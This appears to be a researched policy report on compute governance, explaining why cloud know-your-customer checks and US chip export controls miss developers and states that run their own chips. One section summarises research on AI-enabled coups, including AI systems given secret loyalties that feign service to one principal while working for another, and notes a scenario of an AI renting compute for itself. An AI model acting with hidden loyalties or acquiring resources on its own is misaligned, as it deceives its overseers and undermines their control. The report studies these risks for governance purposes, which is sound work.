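# Why compute know-your-customer rules miss developers and states with their own compute

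## What compute is, and why rules screen the people who buy it

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced of these chips, and researchers and companies have proposed that firms renting out computing power should check their customers much as banks do. Export licensing and these know-your-customer (KYC) checks both take effect when one party sells or rents to another. A company or government that trains and runs AI on chips it already owns triggers neither, because using them involves no sale or rental. Whether that gap matters depends on what compute does, why governments chose to regulate it, and whom they had in mind.

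### Chips, data centres and the cloud

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms (the procedures that turn data into a model) and compute (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The chips that supply compute began as graphics processing units, designed to draw images on screens. Around 2010 to 2012, researchers started using them to train neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, and firms such as Nvidia and Google now design chips for that purpose.

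The largest models need thousands of chips working together in a cluster, inside a building with heavy power and cooling equipment. In 2023, Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The chips and their immediate housings draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. A data centre on this scale can cover several football fields and cost several billion dollars.

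Engineers measure computing work in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or cluster. The total for a job is the chips' combined peak speed multiplied by the share of it they reach in practice and by the running time. An H100 chip peaks at about 990 trillion FLOP per second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that it sustains 30 per cent of that. At that rate, a job of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimated size of the training run that produced OpenAI's GPT-4, takes about 19 million chip-hours and costs roughly $100 million at $5.60 per chip-hour. A job of 10^26 FLOP would occupy some 43,000 chips for 90 days. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 by the legal blog Inside Privacy.

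A training run is the computation in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, images or other data. Developers usually refine the model afterwards, using much less compute. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions. One copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular service runs many copies around the clock, so inference can use more compute in total than training. Amazon's cloud business once put inference at 90 per cent of its machine-learning work, and Nvidia's estimate was 80 to 90 per cent. Both figures come from companies and predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to today's split between training and inference. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the compute available for inference limits how many copies of a model an organisation can run and how fast they work.

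Anyone who wants to use AI chips must either have their own or rent time on someone else's. The industry calls this kind of rental cloud computing. The chips stay in the provider's building, the customer sends instructions over a network, and the provider bills by the hour and can cut the customer off. Most AI developers rent because a large cluster costs so much upfront. A few companies, including Google and Meta, are big enough to own the chips they use.

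The companies that own compute may therefore not be the ones using it, so anyone studying the industry has to count ownership and use separately. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that five companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure does not show who was using the chips or what they were running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) addresses this harder question by estimating how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference.

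### Why governments chose compute

The case for regulating AI through its hardware starts with the difficulty of controlling datasets, published algorithms and trained models. People can copy these easily, and no government can recall the copies. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, for example, and failed. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object with finite capacity. While one user occupies that capacity, another can't use it, and whoever holds the chip can cut off everyone else's access.

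Large clusters are also hard to hide and easy to measure. They need land, permits and a great deal of electricity, and an inspector can count the chips and look up their speed. Clusters matter because more compute has reliably produced more capable models. The compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023, much faster than chips became cheaper, so developers achieved the growth mostly by buying more chips. Only a few organisations can now afford to do this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest data-centre owners will have $770 billion in capital spending this year.

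Few firms supply the hardware. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia designs most data-centre AI chips, and Epoch AI reports that four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. A regulator therefore has few sellers and few large buyers to watch. It can also leave ordinary computing out of the rules, since data-centre AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

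Even so, regulating compute is an imperfect way to regulate AI. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, and some specialised models never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. Researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's openly available models with a single chip and $200. Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable general models will still come from whoever has the most compute, at least while larger training runs keep producing better models. That argument is good enough for this report, because the developers and states in question have some of the largest clusters in the world.

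Two of compute's attractions for regulators work less well against an owner, though. Whoever possesses a chip can exclude others from it, so a cloud provider can cut off a customer, but a company that runs its own data centre has no provider that could cut it off. Satellite images may show that a data centre exists, but as Sastry and colleagues note, learning which models run inside would require the owner to monitor its computers and report on them.

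### Whom the screening was meant to stop

In October 2022, the United States introduced export controls to slow China's progress, above all in military technology. The controls barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, but a Chinese firm could still rent time on those chips in somebody else's data centre.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed to close this gap by having cloud companies identify their largest customers and report the risky ones. Risky customers included organisations with links to China's armed forces and firms on the Entity List, the US government's register of foreign organisations that face export restrictions. They also included shell companies that hide their real owners and non-state groups that might use a powerful model to develop a biological weapon or mount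 cyberattacks. The paper also considered the possibility of an AI system trying to rent computers for itself.

The provider does not know who these customers are or what they want, and KYC is meant to address this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it as verifying a client's identity and intent before granting access, a practice that banks developed against money laundering and terrorist financing. *Beyond Training* (2026) likewise presents KYC as a way to turn cloud access into a chokepoint like those in finance.

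Egan and Heim hoped that the scheme would show the US government which companies were working at the frontier of AI, as well as act as a barrier against foreigners. Officials could then deal with those companies directly. But identity checks add little when the company is already known, as Google is when it runs its own data centres.

### A threat from the owners

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that the people best placed to seize power with AI are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. The names of such people are already well known.

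In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes two kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers use troops to replace a government abruptly. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes the checks on the office until none remain, for example by packing the courts and the legislature. Both have required other people's cooperation. A minority of the army can be enough, but only if the rest believe the matter is settled and stand aside. Officials have to carry out the new orders, and the economy has to keep running. Davidson cites a military regime in Ghana that gave up power after discontent spread through society. Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and employees, which would give a leader much less reason to fear their refusal.

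The 2025 report describes three risk factors. Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to them alone, most dangerously in the armed forces. Someone inside an AI project, most likely a senior executive, could give its systems secret loyalties, so that they appear to serve the army or ministry using them but work for another person, and pass the same loyalty on to the models they help build. A few people could also gain exclusive access to AI that far outperforms everyone else's at weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking. All three depend on AI far more capable than that of 2025. The report considers systems that surpass the best human experts in such fields. The first two risks also depend on governments and armies using the systems.

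Compute determines how large an AI workforce one person can command. Forethought estimates that if AI systems become as efficient per FLOP as the human brain, a leading company could probably run millions or even billions of copies by 2030. Senior figures in a project also influence how it divides its compute, and could direct more of it to their own work. Forethought therefore recommends, as one safeguard, openness about who uses a developer's AI, for what, and with how much compute.

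The case for taking this threat seriously rests on plausible mechanisms and invented scenarios, since nothing of the kind has happened. History gives it partial support. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies have rarely had one. The authors acknowledge broad disagreement about when, or whether, AI will overtake human experts, and they think early countermeasures could make the danger very small. Even readers who doubt the urgency can accept that the suspects lead organisations that may own large amounts of compute, or states that can command it, and assessing compute rules requires only that point. The remedy is also complicated, because heads of state are among the suspects, and Sastry and colleagues warn that stronger government authority over compute would itself centralise power.

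### The argument in steps

The claim that screening misses these actors can be set out as follows.

1. Screening needs a transaction. A seller or provider checks a customer who asks for chips or for computing time. This is a matter of definition.
2. A transaction needs two parties, and the check is worth something only if the party that makes it is separate from the party that undergoes it. This is also a matter of definition.
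3. An owner that uses its own chips is one party. As a statement about owners in general this is true by definition. It takes evidence to show which developers and governments fit the description, and how much of their computing they do this way.
4. So nobody screens the use. This follows for any rule that does nothing but screen customers. Whether it holds in a particular country takes evidence about that country's law, which may reach owners by another route, such as a duty to report.

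The evidence for step 3 is less clear-cut than its logic. Epoch AI writes that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions "presumably mostly" use compute that their parent companies own, which is a reasonable inference from how the companies are organised but not a measurement. Meta also rents some capacity. Other leading developers have relied on cloud companies that also invest in them, as OpenAI has with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. A screening rule can apply in these cases because the developer and the provider are separate firms with contracts between them, although the provider has a financial stake in its customer's success.

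Most owners bought their chips from a seller who could have checked them at the time, but such a check happens only once. It can establish who the buyer is and where the chips are going, but not what the buyer will decide to do with them two years later. Egan and Heim point out that an exporter cannot take a chip back or control its use after delivery, whereas a cloud provider can end a customer's access at any time.

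Lawmakers could also treat a company that supplies compute to its own researchers as a provider with a customer. Egan and Heim left room for this, though they expected that the US government would probably need new legal authority. Heim and colleagues go further and argue that a technology company should not escape oversight by labelling its usage "internal provisions". Such a rule would extend the duty to owners, but it would not create the independent second party that makes a customer check worth having. Data centre staff would be vetting colleagues who answer to the same chief executive. Heim and colleagues see unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports when provider and developer are the same firm or close partners, and they recommend additional scrutiny from outside.

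## How cloud customer verification works and where it stops

When Egan and Heim published their know-your-customer scheme in October 2023, US cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. An email address and a way to pay were usually enough. The scheme would have put the largest customers through a fixed procedure, overseen by a new unit in the Department of Commerce. No government has adopted it as written, but it describes in detail what a cloud check involves, and the department proposed a related rule in January 2024.

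### The scheme in order

The government starts by setting a compute threshold above which the duties apply. Egan and Heim suggested the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Only a handful of models were that large, so the cost would fall on a few big providers and a few well-funded customers. Officials would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it as algorithms became more efficient or raise it as defences against misuse improved. Small specialised models that might help someone design a chemical weapon would stay below the threshold, and Egan and Heim left those to other safeguards.

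The provider must then identify any customer whose project will cross the threshold. It collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and list of directors. For key staff and owners, it also records dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. It checks all of this against official registers. An owner is anyone who holds at least 25 per cent of the company or exercises substantial control over it, so a person who runs a company through others should still appear in the records.

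Providers would also ask customers, in general terms, what the compute is for. Egan and Heim concede that the answer is hard to check. Cloud companies promise their customers privacy, and some sell "confidential computing", which technically prevents the provider from seeing a customer's data.

Providers then count how much compute each customer uses. They already have the figures because they bill by the chip-hour, meaning one chip in use for one hour. Providers often get enough notice from the order itself, since a customer who wants thousands of chips has to negotiate with a sales team. If a customer starts small and keeps adding chips, the provider would keep a running total and issue warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the identity checks would lose access.

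The provider also checks each of these customers against the government's "high-risk" profile and reports any match. A customer might match because it appears on a US sanctions list or the Entity List, its board members or internet traffic have strong links to a country of concern, its source of money is unclear, or it asks for far more compute than the current leading models need. A match does not automatically end the service, but officials could investigate, require a licence, or order the provider to pause or stop it. The provider keeps a record of whom it served and whom it refused, which investigators can use later.

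A large American technology company would match almost none of this profile, except that it would likely request an unusual amount of compute.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

A threshold in FLOP has to become a number that a billing department can use. The conversion is:

chip-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second that runs at 40 per cent utilisation performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 69 million chip-hours, which is roughly 32,000 chips running for 90 days. The provider would issue its warnings at about 35 million and 56 million chip-hours.

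The provider knows how many chips it rented out and of what type, but it cannot tell from the bill how much of their computing capacity the customer used. At 30 per cent utilisation, 10^26 FLOP would take about 93 million chip-hours. A cautious provider that assumed full utilisation would stop the customer at 28 million. Two honest companies could enforce the same threshold at chip-hour limits that differ by more than a factor of three, unless the regulator set one utilisation assumption for everyone or wrote the limit in chip-hours for each type of chip.

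The customer's bill also covers everything it runs. Developers experiment and refine before and after the main training run, and Egan and Heim estimate that the whole process can take two to four times the compute of that run. At the upper estimate, a customer could use 10^26 FLOP of rented compute to produce a model whose main training run took only 2.5 × 10^25. Inference adds chip-hours too, although the scheme was meant to oversee development and left large-scale inference aside. Heim and colleagues are fairly optimistic that providers could distinguish inference from development using technical data they already collect on hardware use. They think a provider could not tell what data went into a model, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

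*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes two recent rentals that give an idea of whom a threshold of this size would catch. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. If each of these chips does twice the work of the one in the example, Tencent would pass 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months, while INF Tech would need about 21 months of continuous use. Tan notes that INF Tech's chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. The threshold therefore identifies roughly the right customer for frontier training.

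### What happened when banks did this

The scheme's main parts come from banking rules. US law requires banks to identify their customers and the people who own them, check risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. Egan and Heim also looked at how those rules had failed.

Banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Customers responded by splitting larger sums across several days or accounts, a practice called structuring, which is now a crime in itself. A developer could similarly try to divide a project into parts that each stay under the threshold, or rent from several providers under different names. Tan adds that anonymous shell companies can hide who owns a customer and virtual private networks can disguise its location.

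A provider may spot one customer posing as several on its own system, since companies already look for people who dodge their terms of service, but it can't see a competitor's customer list. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information, but antitrust law may restrict this among competitors, so the government would have to issue guidance or Congress would have to legislate. Private set intersection could help, because it lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists.

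Splitting a training run is harder than splitting a bank deposit, which loses no value when divided. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly and work best in one place with fast connections between them. Egan and Heim also expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, because AI systems differ so widely in how much compute they use and its cost. Tan still lists spreading training across several clusters as a way to hide its size, but cites no case of a developer doing so. The risk will grow if developers get better at training over slower connections.

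The banks' own compliance was a bigger problem at first. From 1972 to 1985 US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and few banks followed them. In 1985 the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reports then rose sharply, and customers became more evasive. Cloud regulators would start at a further disadvantage, because the companies understand the technology much better than the officials do. Egan and Heim recommend substantial penalties, spot checks and rewards for employees who report violations. Staffing such a regime would be difficult. Tan cites assessments by Congress's auditors that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, is already stretched by enforcing the rules on hardware.

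Financial crime compliance cost US institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. A compute scheme with a high threshold should cost far less, because it would cover few customers. But countries have coordinated their banking rules for decades. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes common standards and publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them. Egan and Heim wanted a similar body for compute, since a customer turned away by one country's providers could otherwise try another's.

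### US rules on cloud customers

The US effort to verify cloud customers began as a response to foreign hackers, who were renting servers in the United States, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could identify them. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 (Federal Register, 2021). It gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose rules that would require US cloud companies to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account. The Commerce Department asked for early comments that September but did not publish a proposal until January 2024.

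By then President Biden had signed an order on AI, in October 2023, which expanded the task. Commerce now also had to make cloud companies report any foreign customer who used their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Each report would give at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign firms that resell American cloud services would have to identify their own foreign customers and report such training through the US provider. (The same order placed separate duties on developers and on owners of large clusters.)

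The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) set out how cloud customer verification would work. Every provider would write a customer identification programme and let the Commerce Department inspect a description of it. The provider would collect each prospective customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, internet addresses and source of payment. It would verify the identities of foreign customers and foreign owners, largely by methods of its own choosing. It would also decide in advance what to do if verification failed, such as refusing the account or watching it more closely while trying again. A provider with a strong enough security programme could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

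A provider would have to report training when it knew that a transaction could allow a foreign customer to train a model of the kind described. Knowledge would include awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by deliberately ignoring the signs. The Secretary would set the technical definition of such a model, possibly with a compute threshold, and update it as the technology changed.

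These duties covered only foreign customers. An American customer would give the basic details, but the provider would not have to verify them unless a foreign owner joined the account or a foreign person bought part of the service. The identity check also had no minimum size. It would apply to a foreigner renting one small server but not to an American company renting 50,000 chips. Egan and Heim had instead proposed full checks on anyone above the threshold, whatever their nationality. Heim and colleagues later recommended that the US government extend the rules to domestic customers who use compute at frontier scale, because dangerous AI could also come from inside the country.

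Cloud companies opposed the proposal. They told the government that it would be very expensive and that capable attackers would use false identities, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the identity checks an important step, but advised the bureau to hold back the AI-training reports until allied countries had agreed to matching rules.

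The rule has not taken effect. On 16 July 2026, eCFR's *Title 15*, the online edition of the Commerce Department's regulations, had rules on technology supply chains and internet-connected vehicles in the relevant chapter but none on identifying cloud customers. Agencies normally send significant rules to the White House for review before publishing them. *Executive Order Review Search Results*, the public list of rules under review, did not include the cloud rule among its 187 entries in early December 2026. Commerce does not appear to have withdrawn the proposal, but nothing suggests it will finish the rule soon.

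Part of the legal basis is also gone, because President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which ended the instruction to collect reports on AI training. The 2021 order rests on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which the president has extended to April 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). The department could therefore still require identity checks on foreign customers.

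In 2026, some cloud companies must check their customers because of conditions in export licences. For certain licensed chip sales to China, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires the recipient to screen remote users with "rigorous" KYC procedures. The law firm Morgan Lewis writes in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) that the government imposes such requirements country by country or case by case. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a November 2026 rule goes further and requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Congress may add to these requirements. Tan reported in May that the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS treat remote access to chips as an export and make providers verify that their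 customers are allowed to have it.

### When the provider is also the user

Extending the Department of Commerce's 2024 *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* to Americans would cover US developers that rent their compute, but not those that own it. The proposal defines a customer as someone who "contracts with an IaaS provider". IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, is cloud rental in which customers run their own software on the provider's machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the term covers services in which the user does not control the hardware and contracts with a third party for access to it. A company that trains a model in its own data centre controls the hardware and contracts with nobody for its use.

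A foreign government with its own data centre falls outside the proposal, both for the same reason and because the duties applied only to US persons who offer cloud services. The bureau stated that a US provider's foreign subsidiary would not count as one.

Egan and Heim saw the problem with in-house compute. They defined a compute provider as an entity that gives access to computing power, and considered extending the term to a company's own facilities if these could exceed the threshold. They wrote that it "could be desirable" for large technology companies to monitor their internal AI computing and keep records in line with the scheme, but they called for more research on the idea and did not develop it. It would probably need new legal authority from another presidential order, since the 2021 order was about accounts that cloud companies open for others. Five months later, Heim and colleagues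 preferred the term "compute provider" to "cloud", partly so that it could include companies such as Meta, which supply compute mainly to themselves.

Changing the definition is easier than making Egan and Heim's procedure work for a company that builds models in its own data centres. Such a company could count its chip-hours, probably more accurately than a cloud provider could, because it can measure utilisation directly. It could also keep records. But the identity check would produce only the company's own name and the names of its directors, which the government already has. When the total reached 50 per cent of the threshold, the warning would go to the people who planned the training run, who would also write the statement of purpose and decide whether to believe it.

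Self-verification fails most clearly when access needs to be cut off. A cloud provider that refuses a customer loses only some of its revenue, while a developer that refuses itself stops its own main project. The developer's managers can overrule or dismiss the employees who call for the cutoff, so if those managers are misusing the system, the check depends on them to stop themselves.

A large company could separate provider from customer on paper, with one subsidiary owning the data centres and another renting from it under a contract. But an ownership check on the customer would show that both have the same parent company, and a chief executive who controls both could still settle any disagreement between them.

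Internal records could still give investigators something to examine after an incident, and an employee who saw false entries could report them. Their value depends on someone outside the company having the right to see them and the means to test them. Bank regulation works this way when a bank invests its own money. The bank files regular accounts with its supervisor and opens its books to examiners, rather than carrying out a customer check on itself.

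## How chip export controls choose whom to check

An owner that never rents compute still has to obtain chips. US export controls apply when advanced chips leave the United States or change hands abroad, and BIS decides which of these exports and transfers need a licence. An export does not have to be a sale, so a company that sends its own servers to its own data centre in Malaysia is exporting them, just as Nvidia is when it ships to a customer there. The controls can therefore apply to an owner that has no customers to check. Whether they do depends mostly on where the owner is headquartered and where the chips are going.

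### Four questions about a shipment

Before shipping a chip, an exporter has to establish what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for.

Advanced AI chips have the classification number 3A090, and computers that contain them have the number 4A090. The main measure of a chip's power is its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

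Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works on. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. The H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Since October 2023, a TPP of 4,800 has been enough to put a chip in the strictest category. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including those TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan.

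BIS sorts destination countries into groups. Group D:5 contains the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). To check the recipient, the exporter consults the Entity List and finds out where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. Under this headquarters test, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. The regulations also forbid unlicensed exports for certain uses, such as weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence.

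An exporter can determine the first three points when it ships the chips, using data sheets, addresses and company registers. It can only predict how the chips will be used, so it is responsible only for what it knew or had strong reason to suspect then.

### From the first controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

The current series of controls began on 7 October 2022 with an interim rule on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed at which they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower connections, which fell just outside the limits. A year later BIS dropped connection speed from the test and relied on processing performance.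 It also extended the licence requirement to more countries and introduced the headquarters test for AI chips, to stop Chinese companies from taking delivery elsewhere.

In autumn 2024 the bureau began letting trusted data-centre owners apply once to become "validated end-users" and then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes the programme as a way to ensure high standards of physical security and cybersecurity at data centres that house advanced AI. Those standards protect the chips and models from outsiders but do little to limit what the owner runs.

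The most ambitious version was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Close allies would have had nearly unrestricted access, countries under arms embargoes almost none, and most other countries a limited supply. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that countries and companies could have had more if they accepted security conditions. The rule would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

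The Diffusion Rule would also have put some limits on American owners. A US company that wanted the broadest authorisation to build abroad would have had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the group of close allies. Those conditions restricted where a company could put its compute, but not what it could train or how it could use the result.

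Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026, and in the meantime companies were unsure which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster. The rescission also removed the classification BIS had created for model weights.

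In the meantime the administration had relaxed the controls on China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200. The newer Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify. Chinese companies might now be able to buy H200s if the Bureau granted a licence, and they could rent Blackwells in another country without one.

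### The rule of November 2026

Renting out computing power was outside the controls because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing it over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, narrows that position considerably. The rule refers throughout to "super intelligence", which a presidential order has made the official term for AI. The BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule's drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

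The main provision covers data centres anywhere outside the United States. An exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. BIS will decide applications case by case. Services that recommend products or posts, such as those run by online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

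Capacity spread across "linked data centres", which are sites networked to share work and data as one system, counts towards the same total. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS might count their capacity together, and whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also suggests that the industry use the comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027, to ask about the threshold and how to calculate the total.

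The licence duty continues after delivery. If a data centre buys its chips for permitted customers and later starts providing significant compute to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must then get a licence, even if they acquired the chips second-hand. Data centres that already had such customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster describes the rule's claims about the legality of some of these earlier arrangements as contestable.

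This is an important exception to the usual one-time check. An owner now has to keep checking its customers for as long as it has the chips, including whether they have direct or indirect Chinese owners. In effect, BIS has created a know-your-customer duty for data centres abroad. But the owner has to go back to BIS only when it takes on a new customer. An owner that stops renting to others and uses all its chips to train its own model has no new customer to report.

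A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end customer is. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent to these countries will end up with someone other than the declared buyer. US officials suspect one Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips in this way, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

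Singapore and Malaysia, the main host countries, both reacted within days. Singapore's government said it was studying the details, and Garekar wrote that the rule could end South-east Asia's data-centre boom (*Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, 2026). Malaysia advised its operators not to host or serve seven companies on the US blacklist, including Megaspeed (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026).

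US companies are largely exempt from the five-country provision. No licence is needed if the company receiving or using the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States, as long as someone files reports. Stan says the US companies themselves file these reports monthly. Morrison Foerster, which covers the provisions in more detail, says whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them. When a US company ships its own servers to its own building, it is both exporter and recipient, so it reports on itself under either account.

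### How many chips reach the threshold

Each H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. If a Blackwell chip does about twice the work of an H100, as the earlier estimates for Tencent and INF Tech assumed, about 380 Blackwells reach it. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia would exceed the threshold about six times over, and Tencent's 15,000, held by a Japanese provider, about 40 times. Japan is not one of the five countries, but the provision on Chinese customers applies there too.

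The threshold is very low compared with a frontier training run. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need about two years to perform the 2 × 10^25 FLOP of GPT-4's training, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, which helps explain the low threshold. If one copy of a large model takes a few dozen chips, 760 could run 20 or 30 copies at once.

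TPP also differs from the FLOP thresholds in proposals for cloud checks because it measures capacity. An operator can add it up from a list of chips without having to guess how heavily or for how long they were used. But the total doesn't depend on time. A customer with 5,000 H100s for a week is far above the threshold, while one with 700 for a year stays below it even though it has seven times as many chip-hours.

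### Three ways to get chips

Suppose a Chinese AI company wants to rent 1,000 H100s from a Malaysian data-centre firm that has not yet bought them. The exporter needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia and the buyer is not American. It also needs one because 1,000 H100s total 15.8 million TPP and the company renting them is Chinese. Renting through a subsidiary in Singapore would not avoid the second requirement, because it depends on where the parent company is headquartered. BIS can refuse the licence, or grant it with conditions on who may use the chips.

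If the Chinese company rented only 500 H100s, the total would be 7.9 million TPP and the provision on Chinese customers would no longer apply. It could then try to rent another 500 from a second, unconnected firm. Each rental would appear to be below the threshold, because the rule adds up capacity only within one data centre or across linked ones. Bank customers did much the same when they split their deposits. BIS could still notice in Malaysia, where each firm would need a licence to import its chips, but it might not in a country where firms don't need one.

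Suppose a US hyperscaler builds a data centre in the same part of Malaysia and fills it with 50,000 H100s, 66 times the threshold. The company has its headquarters in the United States, so the shipment needs no licence as long as the exporter reports it. The hyperscaler would need a licence if it planned to rent more than about 760 of the chips to Chinese companies. If it uses all 50,000 to train its own model, neither provision requires a licence. An outside supplier could report how many chips it delivered and where, but could not know what the hyperscaler did with them.

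A US developer that buys 100,000 H100s for a data centre in Texas has even less to do with BIS. The sale is not an export, so the seller does not need a licence unless it knows that the chips are going abroad. The November rule also does not seem to apply if the developer later rents some of the chips, still in Texas, to a Chinese company, because the regulations treat a change of user as a "transfer (in-country)" only when it happens inside a foreign country. Identifying that customer would fall under the cloud verification rule, which the Commerce Department has never finished.

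A small buyer can therefore face more scrutiny than a much larger one. A licence officer may spend weeks reviewing a Chinese company's request to rent 1,000 chips and never hear of the 100,000 in Texas. Under the November rule, the amount of compute matters only once a customer's nationality has prompted a check. Apart from a few forbidden purposes and any licence conditions, an approved owner can decide which models to train, how many copies to run and who inside the organisation may give them orders. A friendly foreign government that has obtained its chips under licence has largely the same freedom.

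### Chips that a company designs for itself

A developer can also do without Nvidia. Google, for example, designs AI chips for its own data centres. It doesn't buy these chips as finished products, so no seller asks what it wants them for.

The designer still has to hire a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, and usually another firm to package them. Since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has required both to check their customers. The foundry has to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres. If the designer is not on an approved or authorised list, the foundry needs particular kinds of evidence to rebut that presumption. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order AI chips in Taiwan by describing them as something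 else.

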